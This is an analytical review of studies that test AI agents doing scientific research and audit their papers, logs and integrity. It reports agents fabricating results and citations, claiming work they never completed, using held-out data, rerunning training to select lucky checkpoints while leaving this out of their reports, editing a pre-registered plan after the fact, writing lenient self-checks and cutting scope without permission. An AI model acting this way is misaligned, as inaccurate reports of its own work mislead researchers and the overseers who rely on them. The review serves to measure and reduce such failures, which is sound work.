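The network-traffic task, the heating task and several other published examples don't match any entry in the study's list of 100 tasks. They show clearly how the errors happen, but they may come from a larger pool of runs and not from the 800 used to calculate the percentages.

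### The rules that the agents already had

The prompt for the open-ended tasks was a detailed written procedure. It covered the six stages of a run and included explicit rules against several of the errors the judge later recorded.

| Instruction in the prompt | Corresponding failure | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Say what result would show the hypothesis to be wrong | Hypothesis that no result could refute | 44.6% |
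| Never fabricate a plausible-looking number | Invented results | 15.6% |
| List only sources that the agent opened and read | Invented citations or methods | 39.0% |
| Report untested conditions and anything that broke | Omission of critical limitations | 62.2% |

The match is approximate, because the rates also cover the scored tasks. Even so, the agents often broke rules they had been given. In one run, GLM-5.2 hypothesized that research combining three technologies was not yet an established field. It did follow the instruction to state what would refute its hypothesis, but only in form, because it chose a condition that its data could never meet. More than half of the papers in its collection would have to combine all three technologies, and by its own count about 0.67% did.

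All the open-ended runs used these instructions, so we cannot tell how many errors they prevented.

### Reviews that change nothing

The prompt for the last stage required the agent to reread its report as a skeptical peer reviewer and add a review naming the weakest point and the evidence that would change the verdict. In 660 of the 800 runs (82.5%), the agent recorded a critical flaw but still reported its original conclusion.

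In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 calculated how strongly a chemical system favours one of two mirror-image forms. It reported a difference of about 2.0 kcal/mol, compared with exactly 0.0 in a control. In its review, the agent noted that the control could only give zero, because both forms had identical sets of simulated positions. It also noted that individual energies varied by about 9 kcal/mol and that the sign reversed with one random seed. The agent still called the difference "robust" in its final conclusion, and the automated scorer gave the run full marks.

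Fei and colleagues attribute such failures to a missing "metacognitive loop", the ability to check one's work against the evidence, revise it when the evidence does not support it, and question the approach itself. They trace this deficit to the models because the same patterns recur in all eight combinations of model and harness.

That inference is weak. The study was meant to separate the effects of model and harness, but no model ran in more than one harness. All eight combinations used the same six stages, and none stopped an agent from finishing with a known flaw. If this shared setup caused the failures, they would appear in every model.

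A simpler explanation is that the agent followed the prompt literally. The prompt included an instruction to append a review, but none to go back and revise the report. The agent also had to save a preliminary conclusion as soon as it had a first result, because the automated scorer would read only that file. The report came next and the review last. These steps would produce a confident conclusion followed by a criticism of it.

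The prompt required every agent to name a flaw but not to correct it, and the judge's rules then counted an uncorrected flaw as a failure if the judge considered it severe. This arrangement would produce a high failure rate with almost any model.

A comparison between models also favours the simpler explanation. Opus wrote much better reviews than GPT-5 mini. The judge called Opus's reviews superficial in 18 runs and GPT-5 mini's in 60. If poor self-criticism were the obstacle, Opus should have corrected far more of its flaws. But Opus failed to correct a flaw it had identified in 84 runs, and GPT-5 mini did so in 87. The one clear exception is Gemini 3.5 Flash, which did so in 60 runs.

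Crashes and other engineering faults account for only 7.9% of recorded failures. Agents presumably fix most crashes because a crashed program gives them no result to report, whereas a broken baseline still produces a number.

But a missing requirement does not explain everything. The template for the final conclusion included the instruction to "hedge honestly if the evidence is weak", and it referred to the review stage. Opus had this instruction and still wrote "robust". Some agents may also have run out of time to make corrections. Fei and colleagues did not relate failures to the remaining budget, so they cannot rule this out.

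Agents also sometimes failed to act on a correct diagnosis even when doing so would have improved their score. One agent had to recover physical parameters in six problems, and its score was the average of its results relative to a reference. After four attempts, one problem stood at −12.1, while the other five were between −2.4 and +0.9. The agent correctly wrote that the −12.1 dominated the average and decided to make one focused attempt at it. When that failed, it switched to a problem on which it already beat the reference and raised that result from 0.38 to 0.79, which improved the average by 0.07. Reducing the −12.1 shortfall by less than 4% would have improved the average as much. The agent moved on because it believed that the data limited further progress, but it never went back to check.

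The chance to revise is not enough either. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days and told them to obtain AI reviews. Through dozens of rounds of revision, the agents answered criticism by adding caveats but kept pursuing unpromising directions.

The missing requirement is therefore the better explanation for most of the 82.5%, and a weakness in the models probably accounts for some of the rest. Fei and colleagues tested no remedy and leave open whether changes to the harness could make up for that weakness. Finding out would require comparing the original prompt with one that adds an instruction to revise after the review, and with a gate that rejects any report whose conclusion contradicts its own review. If the instruction alone greatly reduced the number of uncorrected flaws, that would suggest the original prompt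 had largely caused them. If agents facing the gate only softened their wording and left the broken baseline in place, the case for a weakness in the models would be much stronger.

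## Arbitrary settings, small samples and undisclosed selection in machine learning research

Fei and colleagues' audit spanned many sciences. In machine learning, three faults are especially hard to spot: settings chosen without a reason, experiments too small to settle the question, and results picked from many runs without disclosure. In each case the code works and the reported number is real, so a grader can identify the error only by comparing the experiment with a reference, such as a published design, the agent's own plan, or the judgment of a researcher who knows the problem. Error rates depend heavily on which comparison a study uses.

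### Experiments rebuilt from published papers

*EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares agents' experimental designs with published ones, using 461 tasks drawn from 51 papers from the 2024 NeurIPS and ICLR conferences. The agent receives a research question, an outline of the method, and the paper's code with the relevant scripts removed. It has 40 minutes to choose the variables, write the missing code, run the experiment and state a conclusion. A model judge compares each part with the original, and software checks whether the code runs. The best combination of model and harness got everything right in 0.5% of attempts, though its model, o3-mini, is now very old.

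The study reports two kinds of design error, with a "prevalence" of 16.05% for incomplete or misclassified variables and 7.62% for irrelevant additions to the procedure. It is unclear what these are percentages of. They can't be shares of all failures, because the entries in the same table add up to more than 170%. The table's caption refers to all agent and model evaluations, which suggests shares of attempts. If so, about one attempt in six had a problem with its variables. The text instead introduces the two figures as a breakdown of design-related failures, in which case they show which design errors are common but not how often agents make any.

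The 7.62% covers everything an agent added that the original experiment did not have, so it is not a rate of bad hyperparameters either. The two published examples are an extra ResNet-50 network and "arbitrary hyperparameter knobs", where "arbitrary" means absent from the reference design. Adding weight decay for a good reason would therefore count as this error, but giving a listed setting a careless value would not. All these figures are limited because a question usually has more than one sound design and the judge has only one to compare against.

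The agents' worst fault was failing to run the experiment at all. Kon and colleagues report that the models running in OpenHands, a harness for coding agents, often wrote plausible answers instead.

*FIRE-Bench* leaves more of the design to the agent. Each of its 30 core tasks comes from a published study of how language models behave. In one task, the agent has to find out how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant document sits in a long prompt. The agent does not see the original design or the published answer, which is that accuracy is highest when the document comes first or last and lowest when it is in the middle. A language model splits the agent's conclusion into claims and checks them against the published ones. The F1 score combines the share of the agent's claims that are correct with the share of the published findings it recovered. The strongest agent scored below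 50 out of 100, and scores varied widely between runs of the same agent.

Most failures came from planning and drawing conclusions, not from coding. The benchmark's list of errors includes omitted controls and runs on very few samples, and both would matter in the task about document position. If an agent tests 20 questions at each position and the model's true accuracy is about 60%, the standard error at each position is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 20), or 11 percentage points. That could hide a moderate dip in accuracy in the middle or create one by chance. With 500 questions, the standard error would be about 2 points. The agent also needs a control in which the model sees only the relevant document, because if the model fails there too, the document's position is not causing the failure.

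However, F1 can't show how often agents make these mistakes, because it measures only whether the conclusion is correct. An agent that tests five questions and happens to state the right pattern gets full credit.

### One good run in fifteen

A single success is weak evidence about an agent, just as a single seed is weak evidence about a method. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) took five award-level papers from 2025, removed each paper's new method from its code, and kept the datasets, evaluation scripts and older baselines. The agent has to invent a method that beats those baselines, using one GPU for up to 24 hours.

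An agent based on GPT-5 attempted each task three times. It completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average and beat the baselines in one of the 15 runs, by 11.5%. In that run it also beat the human researchers' method, which came from a paper that ICML had selected as a spotlight. A developer who published only this run could truthfully but misleadingly report that the agent had surpassed expert researchers. Even if we treat the runs as independent, the agent's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from well under 1% to about 32%. Garikaparthi and colleagues avoid misleading readers by reporting the average of the three runs as well as the best.

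Recurring failures included impatience and overconfidence in weak hypotheses. Performance levelled off after about nine hours. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 were similarly unreliable.

The number of runs a fair comparison needs depends on how large the true difference between the methods is relative to the noise. If two methods truly differ by Δ, and the measured difference between one run of each has standard deviation *s*, a single comparison ranks them correctly with probability Φ(Δ/*s*), assuming roughly normal noise. That probability is 84% when Δ equals *s* and 69% when Δ is half of *s*. Averaging *n* runs of each method divides *s* by √*n*, so 16 runs of each would raise the 69% to about 98%.

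Gaps between methods are usually small in at least one area of machine learning. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) used 1,030 independent runs to compare methods for automatically improving agents. For more than 60% of the pairs of methods, the true gap was smaller than one standard deviation of a single-run comparison. A table with one run per method would identify the best of four methods 51% to 73% of the time on three benchmarks and 33% of the time on a fourth; random guessing would be right 25% of the time. None of the published results the study set out to check included a variance estimate. Researchers were therefore running too few repetitions before agents did, and an agent that learned from published papers would do the same.

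Reliable comparisons can require many runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* estimated that telling apart the coding agents it observed on one model would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. It also found that improvements can be specific to the data used for tuning. The gains shrank by two thirds when the researchers tested the agents' solutions on a later year of data.

### Complete papers, with the guidelines in hand

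ResearchGym's agents had to beat baselines that someone else had prepared, but an agent that writes a whole paper chooses its own baselines, datasets and number of repetitions, so it has many more ways to make a weak experiment look adequate. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three coding agents write 117 papers on 13 computer science topics. Two of the researchers inspected each paper together with its code, logs and results.

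A paper counted as underpowered if, for example, it used one small dataset where several were needed, one model size where the claim required a range, or one random seed for a comparison that depends on chance. It counted as failing to follow its plan if, for example, the plan named a baseline that never appeared in the code. The third main fault was a mismatch between the paper and the agent's own files, in results or settings, such as a learning rate in the text that differed from the one in the configuration file.

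| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underpowered experiments | 25.6% | 41.0% | 82.1% |
| Plan not followed | 17.9% | 20.5% | 33.3% |
| Results or settings differ from the files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Experiments planned per paper | 10.6 | 5.7 | 13.2 |
| Hours per paper | 13.0 | 6.8 | 4.1 |

Kimi Code planned the most experiments and spent the least time. It reported baselines it had never run and invented some results. Codex planned about half as many experiments as Claude Code, and its papers almost always matched its files. It described many of them as pilot studies, which the researchers' definition counted as underpowered. Codex's 41% therefore partly reflects modest claims about small experiments, a much less serious fault than confident claims about them.

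Each agent wrote 39 papers, so the difference between 17.9% and 20.5% is one paper. The gap between 5% and 77% is far too large to be chance. The two inspectors judged each paper jointly, so the study does not measure how often independent judges would agree on what counts as underpowered. They did not inspect the code of human-written papers in the same way, and many of those would presumably be underpowered by the same standard too.

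Written guidelines covered every stage of the agents' work, and Zhang and colleagues published the machine learning version. Several rules correspond to the faults in the table. Agents had to carry out every step of the plan, could not drop experiments just because a pilot looked slow, and had to make every number in the paper match the results exactly. All three agents worked under such rules, but violations ranged from rare to routine depending on the agent. Since no agent worked without the guidelines, we can't tell how many faults the guidelines prevented.

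The guidelines may have made the handling of random seeds worse. They require "a fixed random seed for reproducibility" and the same seed for the new method and all baselines, and two checklists repeat this requirement. A fixed seed lets someone repeat a run exactly, but it does not show whether the result was due to chance. Some passages imply that there will be several seeds, and the sample output includes a standard deviation, but no rule requires more than one. The guidelines also suggest using fewer seeds if the plan exceeds the time budget. An agent could follow every rule about seeds and still produce a comparison that the inspectors would call underpowered.

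Zhang and colleagues argue that computing power was not the obstacle. They reran Codex on faster hardware for the eight topics that required a GPU, and its average review score fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26 out of 10. This is only indirect evidence about sample size, because the score also covers qualities such as novelty and clarity. The figures for Kimi Code support the argument better, because it had more time than it used.

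### Two questions with unpublished answers

Small samples are hardest to excuse when an agent has plenty of money and time, as the agents did in a study by Kirgis and colleagues. The study took its questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet public, using the central question of each. One concerned the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other asked for a way to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model calls, additional GPU credit, and full internet access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

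The reviewers rejected both papers, giving the personas paper a 2 and the tabular paper a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. Both reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled their own early ideas. The agents also handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments without help. But they tested their hypotheses on small datasets that were synthetic or hand-picked, and quickly abandoned each hypothesis.

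The agent working on tabular data tried six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours. It had about 110 hours left but never changed its approach again, and its paper argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". In its own final review, the agent also noted that six failed measures did not establish the general conclusion. This overclaim is unusual because the exaggerated finding is negative. A weak test often misses a real effect. By the formula above, a method whose true advantage is half a standard deviation will lose a single comparison 31% of the time.

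Kirgis and colleagues identify five recurring failures:

- poor judgment about what a publishable result requires
- unimaginative responses when a design turned out to be flawed
- failure to abandon a dead end and start again
- poor use of time and money
- instruction drift, meaning that agents acknowledged explicit rules early on and later ignored them

Both agents stopped with more than half of their budget for model calls unspent, so cost does not explain the small experiments. Another run on the tabular question, using GPT-5.6 Sol, spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses. It began testing its chosen method at a larger scale only when most of the money was gone. It did find a real dataset, but its experiments were also underpowered.

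After seeing agents explore too hastily in pilot runs, the researchers added a minimum exploration time and a gate that prevented the agent from writing its paper during the first 48 hours. A second agent could lift the gate if it judged the exploration sufficient. In the personas run, the agent planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours. It got some positive results from the first, ignored the other two, and finished exploring after five hours. Because the gate only controlled when the agent could start writing, the agent could comply and still spend the remaining time on a single idea.

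Agents broke simpler rules as well. Both papers exceeded the page limit, which would have led NeurIPS to reject them without review, and one of the two agents never used the paid review it had been told to get. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that the instructions were lost when the harness condensed the conversation to fit the model's context window. A bug also forced the harness to reset the session five times in one run and 14 times in the other, and the agent lost some of its context each time. The researchers doubt that the resets mattered much, since the two papers were about equally poor. In the GPT-5.6 Sol run, the model reread its instructions on every turn, which could have tested whether condensing was to blame, but the account of that run does not cover whether the model strayed from them any less.

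The agents did not hide any of this. The researchers read the logs and code and found no case in which an agent had misrepresented its data to make its results look better. Agents repeatedly dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, still thought its results were clearly "a result of post hoc choices". This is compatible with the researchers' finding, because an agent can openly report choices that it made after seeing the data.

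The evidence comes from two questions and five runs, including the pilots, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents also had to submit a paper even if their research failed, which may have encouraged them to overstate a series of failures as a general negative finding.

### Rerunning until the score improves

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes agents that behaved less honestly. It summarises InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a technique for post-training, the stage that improves a language model after its initial training. Their techniques had to beat a strong baseline. Epoch AI then compared the improvement with that of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither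 agent had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

When their ideas failed to improve the scores, both agents repeated nearly identical training runs and exploited the random variation between them. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", a checkpoint being a saved version of the model. This is the same selection effect as picking the best of twenty equally good classifiers. Fable 5's report mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some metrics, and Sol's did not mention them. According to Owen and Bye, the transcripts show that both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores.

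When Epoch AI excluded the illegitimate gains and compared the methods after similar amounts of time, Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, and even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods. According to Owen's full report (2026), Fable 5 achieved 2%, which amounts to no real improvement. A more generous assessment put Sol's figure at 35%, but the drop from 35% to 15% does not measure the effect of selection alone, because the lower figure also accounts for how considerably Sol's method slowed training.

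Fable 5's 2% result may reflect a deliberate restriction as much as the model's skill. Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research, and Kirgis and colleagues left it out of their study for that reason. The restriction would not explain why the model reported its reruns so poorly.

Repeating a training run is good practice if the researcher reports the average and the spread. The agents ran the repetitions that underpowered papers lack, but used them to find a lucky result rather than to measure how much results vary by chance. A harness that logged every run and calculated the average automatically could have made the same runs useful as evidence.

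GPT-5.6 Sol was tested both here and in Kirgis and colleagues' study, but behaved differently. On the open research question, it recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result. On InnovationEval, it inflated its score and omitted the reruns from its report. The comparison is only suggestive, because the prompts and other conditions differed and there were very few runs. One possible explanation is that InnovationEval gave the agent a score to beat. Lucky reruns help an agent reach a target score but do little for a paper that a reviewer will judge as a whole. If this explanation is right, an agent that behaves honestly on open questions may still behave dishonestly on benchmarks.

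Newer models did somewhat better, but their results are hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO, though it did not match the original. Its training data probably included the SDPO paper, and it did not mention the method in its report.

### Do agents favour their own method?

Tuning the new method while leaving the baseline at its defaults gives the new method an unfair advantage that, unlike a lucky score, does not disappear on a fresh test set. Suppose two methods are equally good, and the true accuracy of each varies across reasonable settings with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of 20 settings would be about 3.7 points better than an average one. That advantage is real and would appear again on new data, but it would not show which method is better, because the baseline would gain just as much from the same search.

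The studies do not measure this directly, partly because they mean different things by a bad setting.

| Study | What counts as a fault in the settings | What it shows about unequal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Kon and colleagues | A setting that the published experiment did not have | Nothing, because the grading does not compare effort |
| *FIRE-Bench* | A bad setting lowers the score only if it changes the conclusion | Nothing, because most tasks involve no new method |
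| Garikaparthi and colleagues | The grader scores only the final result | Little, because the baselines come with the task |
| Zhang and colleagues | A value in the paper that differs from the code | Nothing, because an unfair setting passes if the paper reports it correctly |
| Kirgis and colleagues | A choice that an expert finds poorly justified | Something, but only in individual cases |
| Owen and Bye | Near-identical reruns used to raise a score | Unequal selection, but not unequal tuning of hyperparameters |

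None of these definitions covers the ordinary case of an agent that sets a learning rate without giving a reason. So there is no good estimate of how often agents do this, and the 7.62% from EXP-Bench should not be used as one.

There is better evidence of unfair baselines, but it mostly concerns problems other than unequal tuning. Zhang and colleagues found that all three agents tended to compare their methods with older baselines, even when the agents' own papers discussed newer ones. They instructed agents in their guidelines to give every baseline the same computing power and tuning, but the published rates do not show how often agents complied. Fei and colleagues report a failure rate for weak or missing baselines and ablations, which also covers much more than tuning.

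Agents do tune what they are asked to improve. In one test, frontier models tried to shorten the time needed to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that most of the gains Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made over the existing solution came from adjusting the length of the training schedule. Such tuning is legitimate when speed is the only goal, but it would be an error for a paper to credit the resulting gain to a new method. The post does not show that agents neglect baselines when they are responsible for both sides of a comparison.

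The most direct evidence that treating methods equally can change a result comes from a single run in the personas study. An AI reviewer rejected the agent's first draft and demanded stronger experiments. The agent then trained a rival method with the same budget as its own, and the result overturned the paper's main claim. Researchers could apply this test systematically by counting in the logs how many settings an agent tried for each method, giving the baseline the same number of trials, and measuring how much of the reported lead remains.

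## Research papers written under stated rules of conduct

Several of the agents described so far worked under written rules, but the studies only roughly matched their failures to those rules. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) stated rules of conduct in each task and graded every paper against each rule. Nine agents each attempted 15 open research problems, producing 135 papers. Of these, 114 failed the check on conduct, and none met every condition of its task.

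### The problems and the rules

Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, each proposed follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. All the work could be done in code. About half the problems were exploratory, such as finding how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate. There were no published answers to compare against, so the grader checked whether the work met conditions the scientists had approved in advance.

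The agent received the original paper with its code and data, and a task description that stated the rules of conduct. Every number in the agent's paper had to trace to an entry in the logs. In a task on simulating plasma waves with a quantum chip, the agent also had to record its method in a dated file before the validation runs, log any approach it abandoned, and disclose any change to the parts of the setup meant to stay fixed. It had to produce the baseline results with its own simulator and report every test point named in its plan.

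Claude Opus 5 drafted the task descriptions and grading questions, and the scientists made 112 edits. One edit relaxed a rule that could have discouraged good research. The draft had prohibited agents from adjusting a grid of test points after seeing results to get a tidier answer. The revised rule allowed them to add more closely spaced points to locate a boundary, but not to remove points to hide unfavourable results.

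The agents had no time limit, could use the internet, and had eight powerful GPUs for the six tasks that needed them. When an agent ended its session, the harness restarted it and had it judge whether the work was complete, up to five times. The agent therefore had several chances to compare its paper with the rules.

GPT-6 Astra graded each paper four times on about 18 integrity questions. A paper passed a question if it passed in at least three of the four gradings, and it passed the integrity check only if it passed every question.

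### Six of nine agents never passed

| Agent | Papers passing every integrity question (of 15) | Papers passing at least 90% of them | Integrity questions passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 13 | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 9 | 88.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 9 | 90.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 66.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 0 | 64.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 0 | 59.5% |
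| Kimi K3 | 0 | 0 | 57.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 0 | 54.4% |

The check is strict, since an agent with a 95% chance of passing each of 18 independent questions would pass all of them in only 40% of its papers. Lee and colleagues call the 114 failing papers "not honest", which is too harsh for some of the violations. One paper claimed ten random seeds when the agent had run nine, and another claimed 400 rounds of training when its logs recorded only 320. But strictness doesn't explain the results of the bottom six agents, which failed between a third and almost half of the questions.

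| Violation | Papers (of 135) |
|---|---|
| Paper and code do not match | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 |
| False claims of completed work | 68 |
| Held-out data used during development | 23 |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 |
| Misreported baseline results | 15 |
| Hard-coded results presented as computed | 2 |

A paper can have several violations. The breakdown is not quite complete, because it covers at most two of GPT-6 Astra's four failing papers.

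Alfaqeeh and colleagues sorted the same verdicts by rule. Papers failed 52% of the questions about whether the paper matched the code, 38% of those about tracing numbers, 32% of those about disclosing changes to the fixed setup, and 27% of those about keeping to the plan. They failed only 5% of the questions about selective reporting and 1% of those about hard-coded values. Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that the agents mostly reported their work inaccurately and rarely cheated outright.

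That conclusion is reasonable for hard-coded values but weaker for other kinds of misconduct. The claim that test-set leakage almost never occurred is hard to reconcile with the 23 papers that used held-out data during development. Selective reporting may also be more common than the grader's verdicts suggest, because an agent that keeps no record of its discarded runs leaves little evidence of it. Required files or records, including the dated plan, the logs for each seed and the list of attempts, were inadequate in 128 of the 135 submissions.

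Clear rules did not ensure compliance. All nine agents had the same rules and tasks, yet the number of passing papers ranged from 0 to 11 per agent. The models ran in different harnesses, which may explain part of the difference. Alfaqeeh and colleagues note that the software's completion check much more often failed to run for some Claude agents than for others. Extra time doesn't seem to have helped. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 1.3 hours per paper and DeepSeek V4 Pro took 19.5, and an agent's longer runs were no more compliant than its shorter ones.

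As in Fei and colleagues' study, every agent worked under the rules, so the effect of the rules is unknown. They may be why only two papers contained hard-coded results, or the agents might have avoided hard-coding anyway.

### Lenient checks and smaller experiments

To find out why agents fell short, Lee and colleagues examined 64 trajectories for three habits. In 58, the agent checked its own work too leniently, either treating a narrow check as proof that it had met a broader requirement or accepting a result despite contrary evidence. In 34, it recognised that it had missed a requirement but moved on, much as Fei and colleagues' agents left flaws in place after their self-reviews. In 21, it reduced the scope of the work without permission.

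Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two resolutions, but its launch script included them at only one. It then wrote a completion checker that took its list of runs from the launch script. The checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned experiments had never been scheduled. The agent continued to trust this result in later reviews. It would have found the gap by comparing the runs with its original plan.

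Agents also scaled down experiments to save time when they did not need to. One task required experiments on colour images with 64 learned filters. GLM-5.3 estimated that six runs would take 30 hours, considered whether that was too slow, and used 16 filters and smaller images instead.

In the plasma-wave task, Kimi K3 had to compare its quantum simulation with an independent solution of the plasma equations. After many attempts, it substituted a classical approximation derived from the quantum model itself. Agreement between the two would show that the approximation works, but not that the model describes a plasma. The agent also noticed that its dated plan described a different starting condition from the one in its runs, and apparently resolved the conflict by editing the plan, the kind of rewriting Xia and Wang warn about.

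These habits varied by agent. GPT-5.6 Sol checked itself too leniently in 6 of its 12 trajectories, while the other six agents in the published list did so in all 52 of theirs. Scope reductions occurred in 12 of 17 trajectories from the three open-weight models and in 9 of 47 from the others. Lee and colleagues describe the sample as covering all nine agents, but the list omits GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, two of the three agents that ever passed the integrity check.

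The figure of 58 also includes mistakes that the agents later corrected. GLM-5.3 once concluded that its simulation had reproduced the known rate at which a strong electric field creates particles. It later found that its result was 39 times the theoretical value and withdrew the claim. Claude Opus 5 proposed the examples of each habit, and three of the researchers checked them. All three agreed on 156 of 192 labels.

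### Invented numbers and misattributed ones

In 2025, agents often made up their results. *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet by having it run experiments for ten machine learning tasks. In eight of them, the agent reported results from synthetic or placeholder data instead of the real experiment. Typically a program crashed or a software dependency was missing, and the agent filled the gap with plausible results, even when explicitly instructed not to fabricate them. In one case, a human reviewer noticed unrealistic scores in the paper, and an AI judge identified the simulated results in the code.

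The often-quoted rate of 80% is based on these ten tasks, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. Chen and colleagues also compared ten papers from their own system with ten from The AI Scientist v2, and found faked results in more than half of each set. Human annotators confirmed these cases, but they checked only evidence that AI judges had selected.

Two of Lee and colleagues' 135 papers had hard-coded results, which suggests that newer agents usually run real experiments. The tasks and definitions differ too much to calculate an improvement. To find out where the newer agents' unsupported numbers came from, Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. Forty-five were settings or extraction errors.

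| Label | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Traceable to the result that the paper describes | 158 |
| Present in the files, but only for something else | 47 |
| No source found | 6 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 existed somewhere in the agent's files. After adjusting for how they had sampled the numbers, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate the share at 81%. One paper gave an average error of 0.045 that was a standard deviation from a different run. Another credited a new method with the baseline's score of 0.9992. A third described a result from a single seed as an average over three seeds.

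These are clear cases of misattribution, but the figure of four in five probably overstates how common it is, because an invented number can match something in the files by coincidence. One paper reported that a method multiplied the number of quantum operations by 1.57, and the closest match was a step's running time of 1.57 seconds in a log. The agent may well have invented or miscalculated the number in the paper. To measure how often such coincidences occur, Alfaqeeh and colleagues changed the last digits of reported numbers and found 88% of the resulting wrong values somewhere in the files. Most of the unsupported numbers would therefore have matched something even if the agents had invented them all.

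Alfaqeeh and colleagues say that only a few of the 47 matched an unrelated line, which supports their interpretation, but they don't publish a count for each kind of error. The six numbers without a source aren't all fabrications, since some are quotations from earlier papers and others may come from unsaved calculations.

The labels also cover numbers but not procedures. In half of the 135 papers, the agent claimed work it had not completed. Some of these claims may be small exaggerations, like the missing tenth seed, but invented procedures were clearly more common than hard-coded results.

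Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend inserting numbers into papers directly from the result files and expect this to remove most misattribution. It would prevent copying mistakes, but an agent could still insert the baseline's score where its own score belongs.

### Tracing a number to its source

The obvious automated check is to search the agent's files for each reported number. In the labelled samples, 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers passed this check. Misattributed numbers pass because they are, by definition, in the files. Other unsupported numbers can pass by coincidence, which is likely when the result files are large. Suppose a paper reports 0.437, one of about 1,000 three-decimal values between 0 and 1. If the files contain 5,000 numbers spread evenly over that range, the chance that at least one rounds to 0.437 is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99%.

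Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that tests whether the matching entry describes the same thing as the sentence. It uses fixed rules and no language model. It first collects the words around each number in the paper, or the row label, column heading and caption if the number is in a table. Then it finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the same value, ignoring large blocks of raw data. It scores how well the words match:

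*s* = |*C* ∩ *E*| / (√|*C* ∪ *E*| · √|*C*|)

Here *C* is the set of words around the number, and *E* is the set of words in the entry's label and file path. The numerator counts the words that appear in both. If the sentence has ten relevant words, the entry has five and they share three, then *s* = 3 / (√12 × √10), or about 0.27. The checker requires *s* to be at least 0.12.

A number can still score well by chance, so the checker repeats the search with up to ten slightly different values and certifies the original only if it scores higher than all of them. In one paper, an entropy of 0.8749 bits matched an entry labelled "half_chain_entropy_bits" with a value of 0.87487. It scored 0.38, higher than all the alternatives, which included 0.8747 and 0.8751, so the checker certified it. The misattributed 0.1000 described earlier scored only 0.11 and failed.

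Of the 85 numbers the checker certified, 78 (92%) came from the right source. The word score accounts for this precision. The test with neighbouring values did not improve precision on the labelled numbers, but it cut the share of deliberately wrong values that the checker certified from 18.9% to 1.3%. The test would therefore matter most if an agent invented its numbers.

The checker's main drawback is that it certifies only 23% of reported results. In a separate test sample, an estimated 57% of the results it did not certify were still traceable. A failure to certify is therefore a reason for a person to check the result, but it is usually not evidence of an error. Certification also covers only where a number came from, not whether the experiment was sound.

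Given the same evidence as the human annotators, the language model Claude Opus 5.5 recognised more of the traceable numbers than the checker did, but it also accepted more unsupported ones. It recognised 95% of the traceable numbers and accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed ones, while the checker accepted 7 of all 53 unsupported numbers. On the data not used for tuning, the two methods agreed in accepting 52 numbers, of which 51 were traceable.

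All these figures depend on labels from two members of the research team, who worked without seeing the checker's verdicts. Their kappa on the numbers that both labelled was 0.89, up from 0.75 before the first annotator revised four labels that conflicted with the written rules.

### The judge was also a contestant

GPT-6 Astra graded its own papers and those of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, and these two agents had the most passing papers. Lee and colleagues compared the grader with the scientists, and the two agreed on all 41 judgments about whether papers had achieved the research goal. They also asked the scientists about the papers' weaknesses and scientific quality, but not about integrity. They found that GPT-6 Astra gave the same integrity verdict in all four gradings for 86.5% of a sample of papers, compared with 69.2% for Claude Opus 5.5. A biased grader can also be consistent,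 so this result doesn't rule out bias.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 papers under the same rules. It passed 12 on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. The table shows the share of integrity questions that each judge marked as failed.

| Agents | Papers | GPT-6 Astra as judge | Claude Opus 5.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 13 | 16.7% | 8.1% |
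| Open-weight | 9 | 27.6% | 23.9% |

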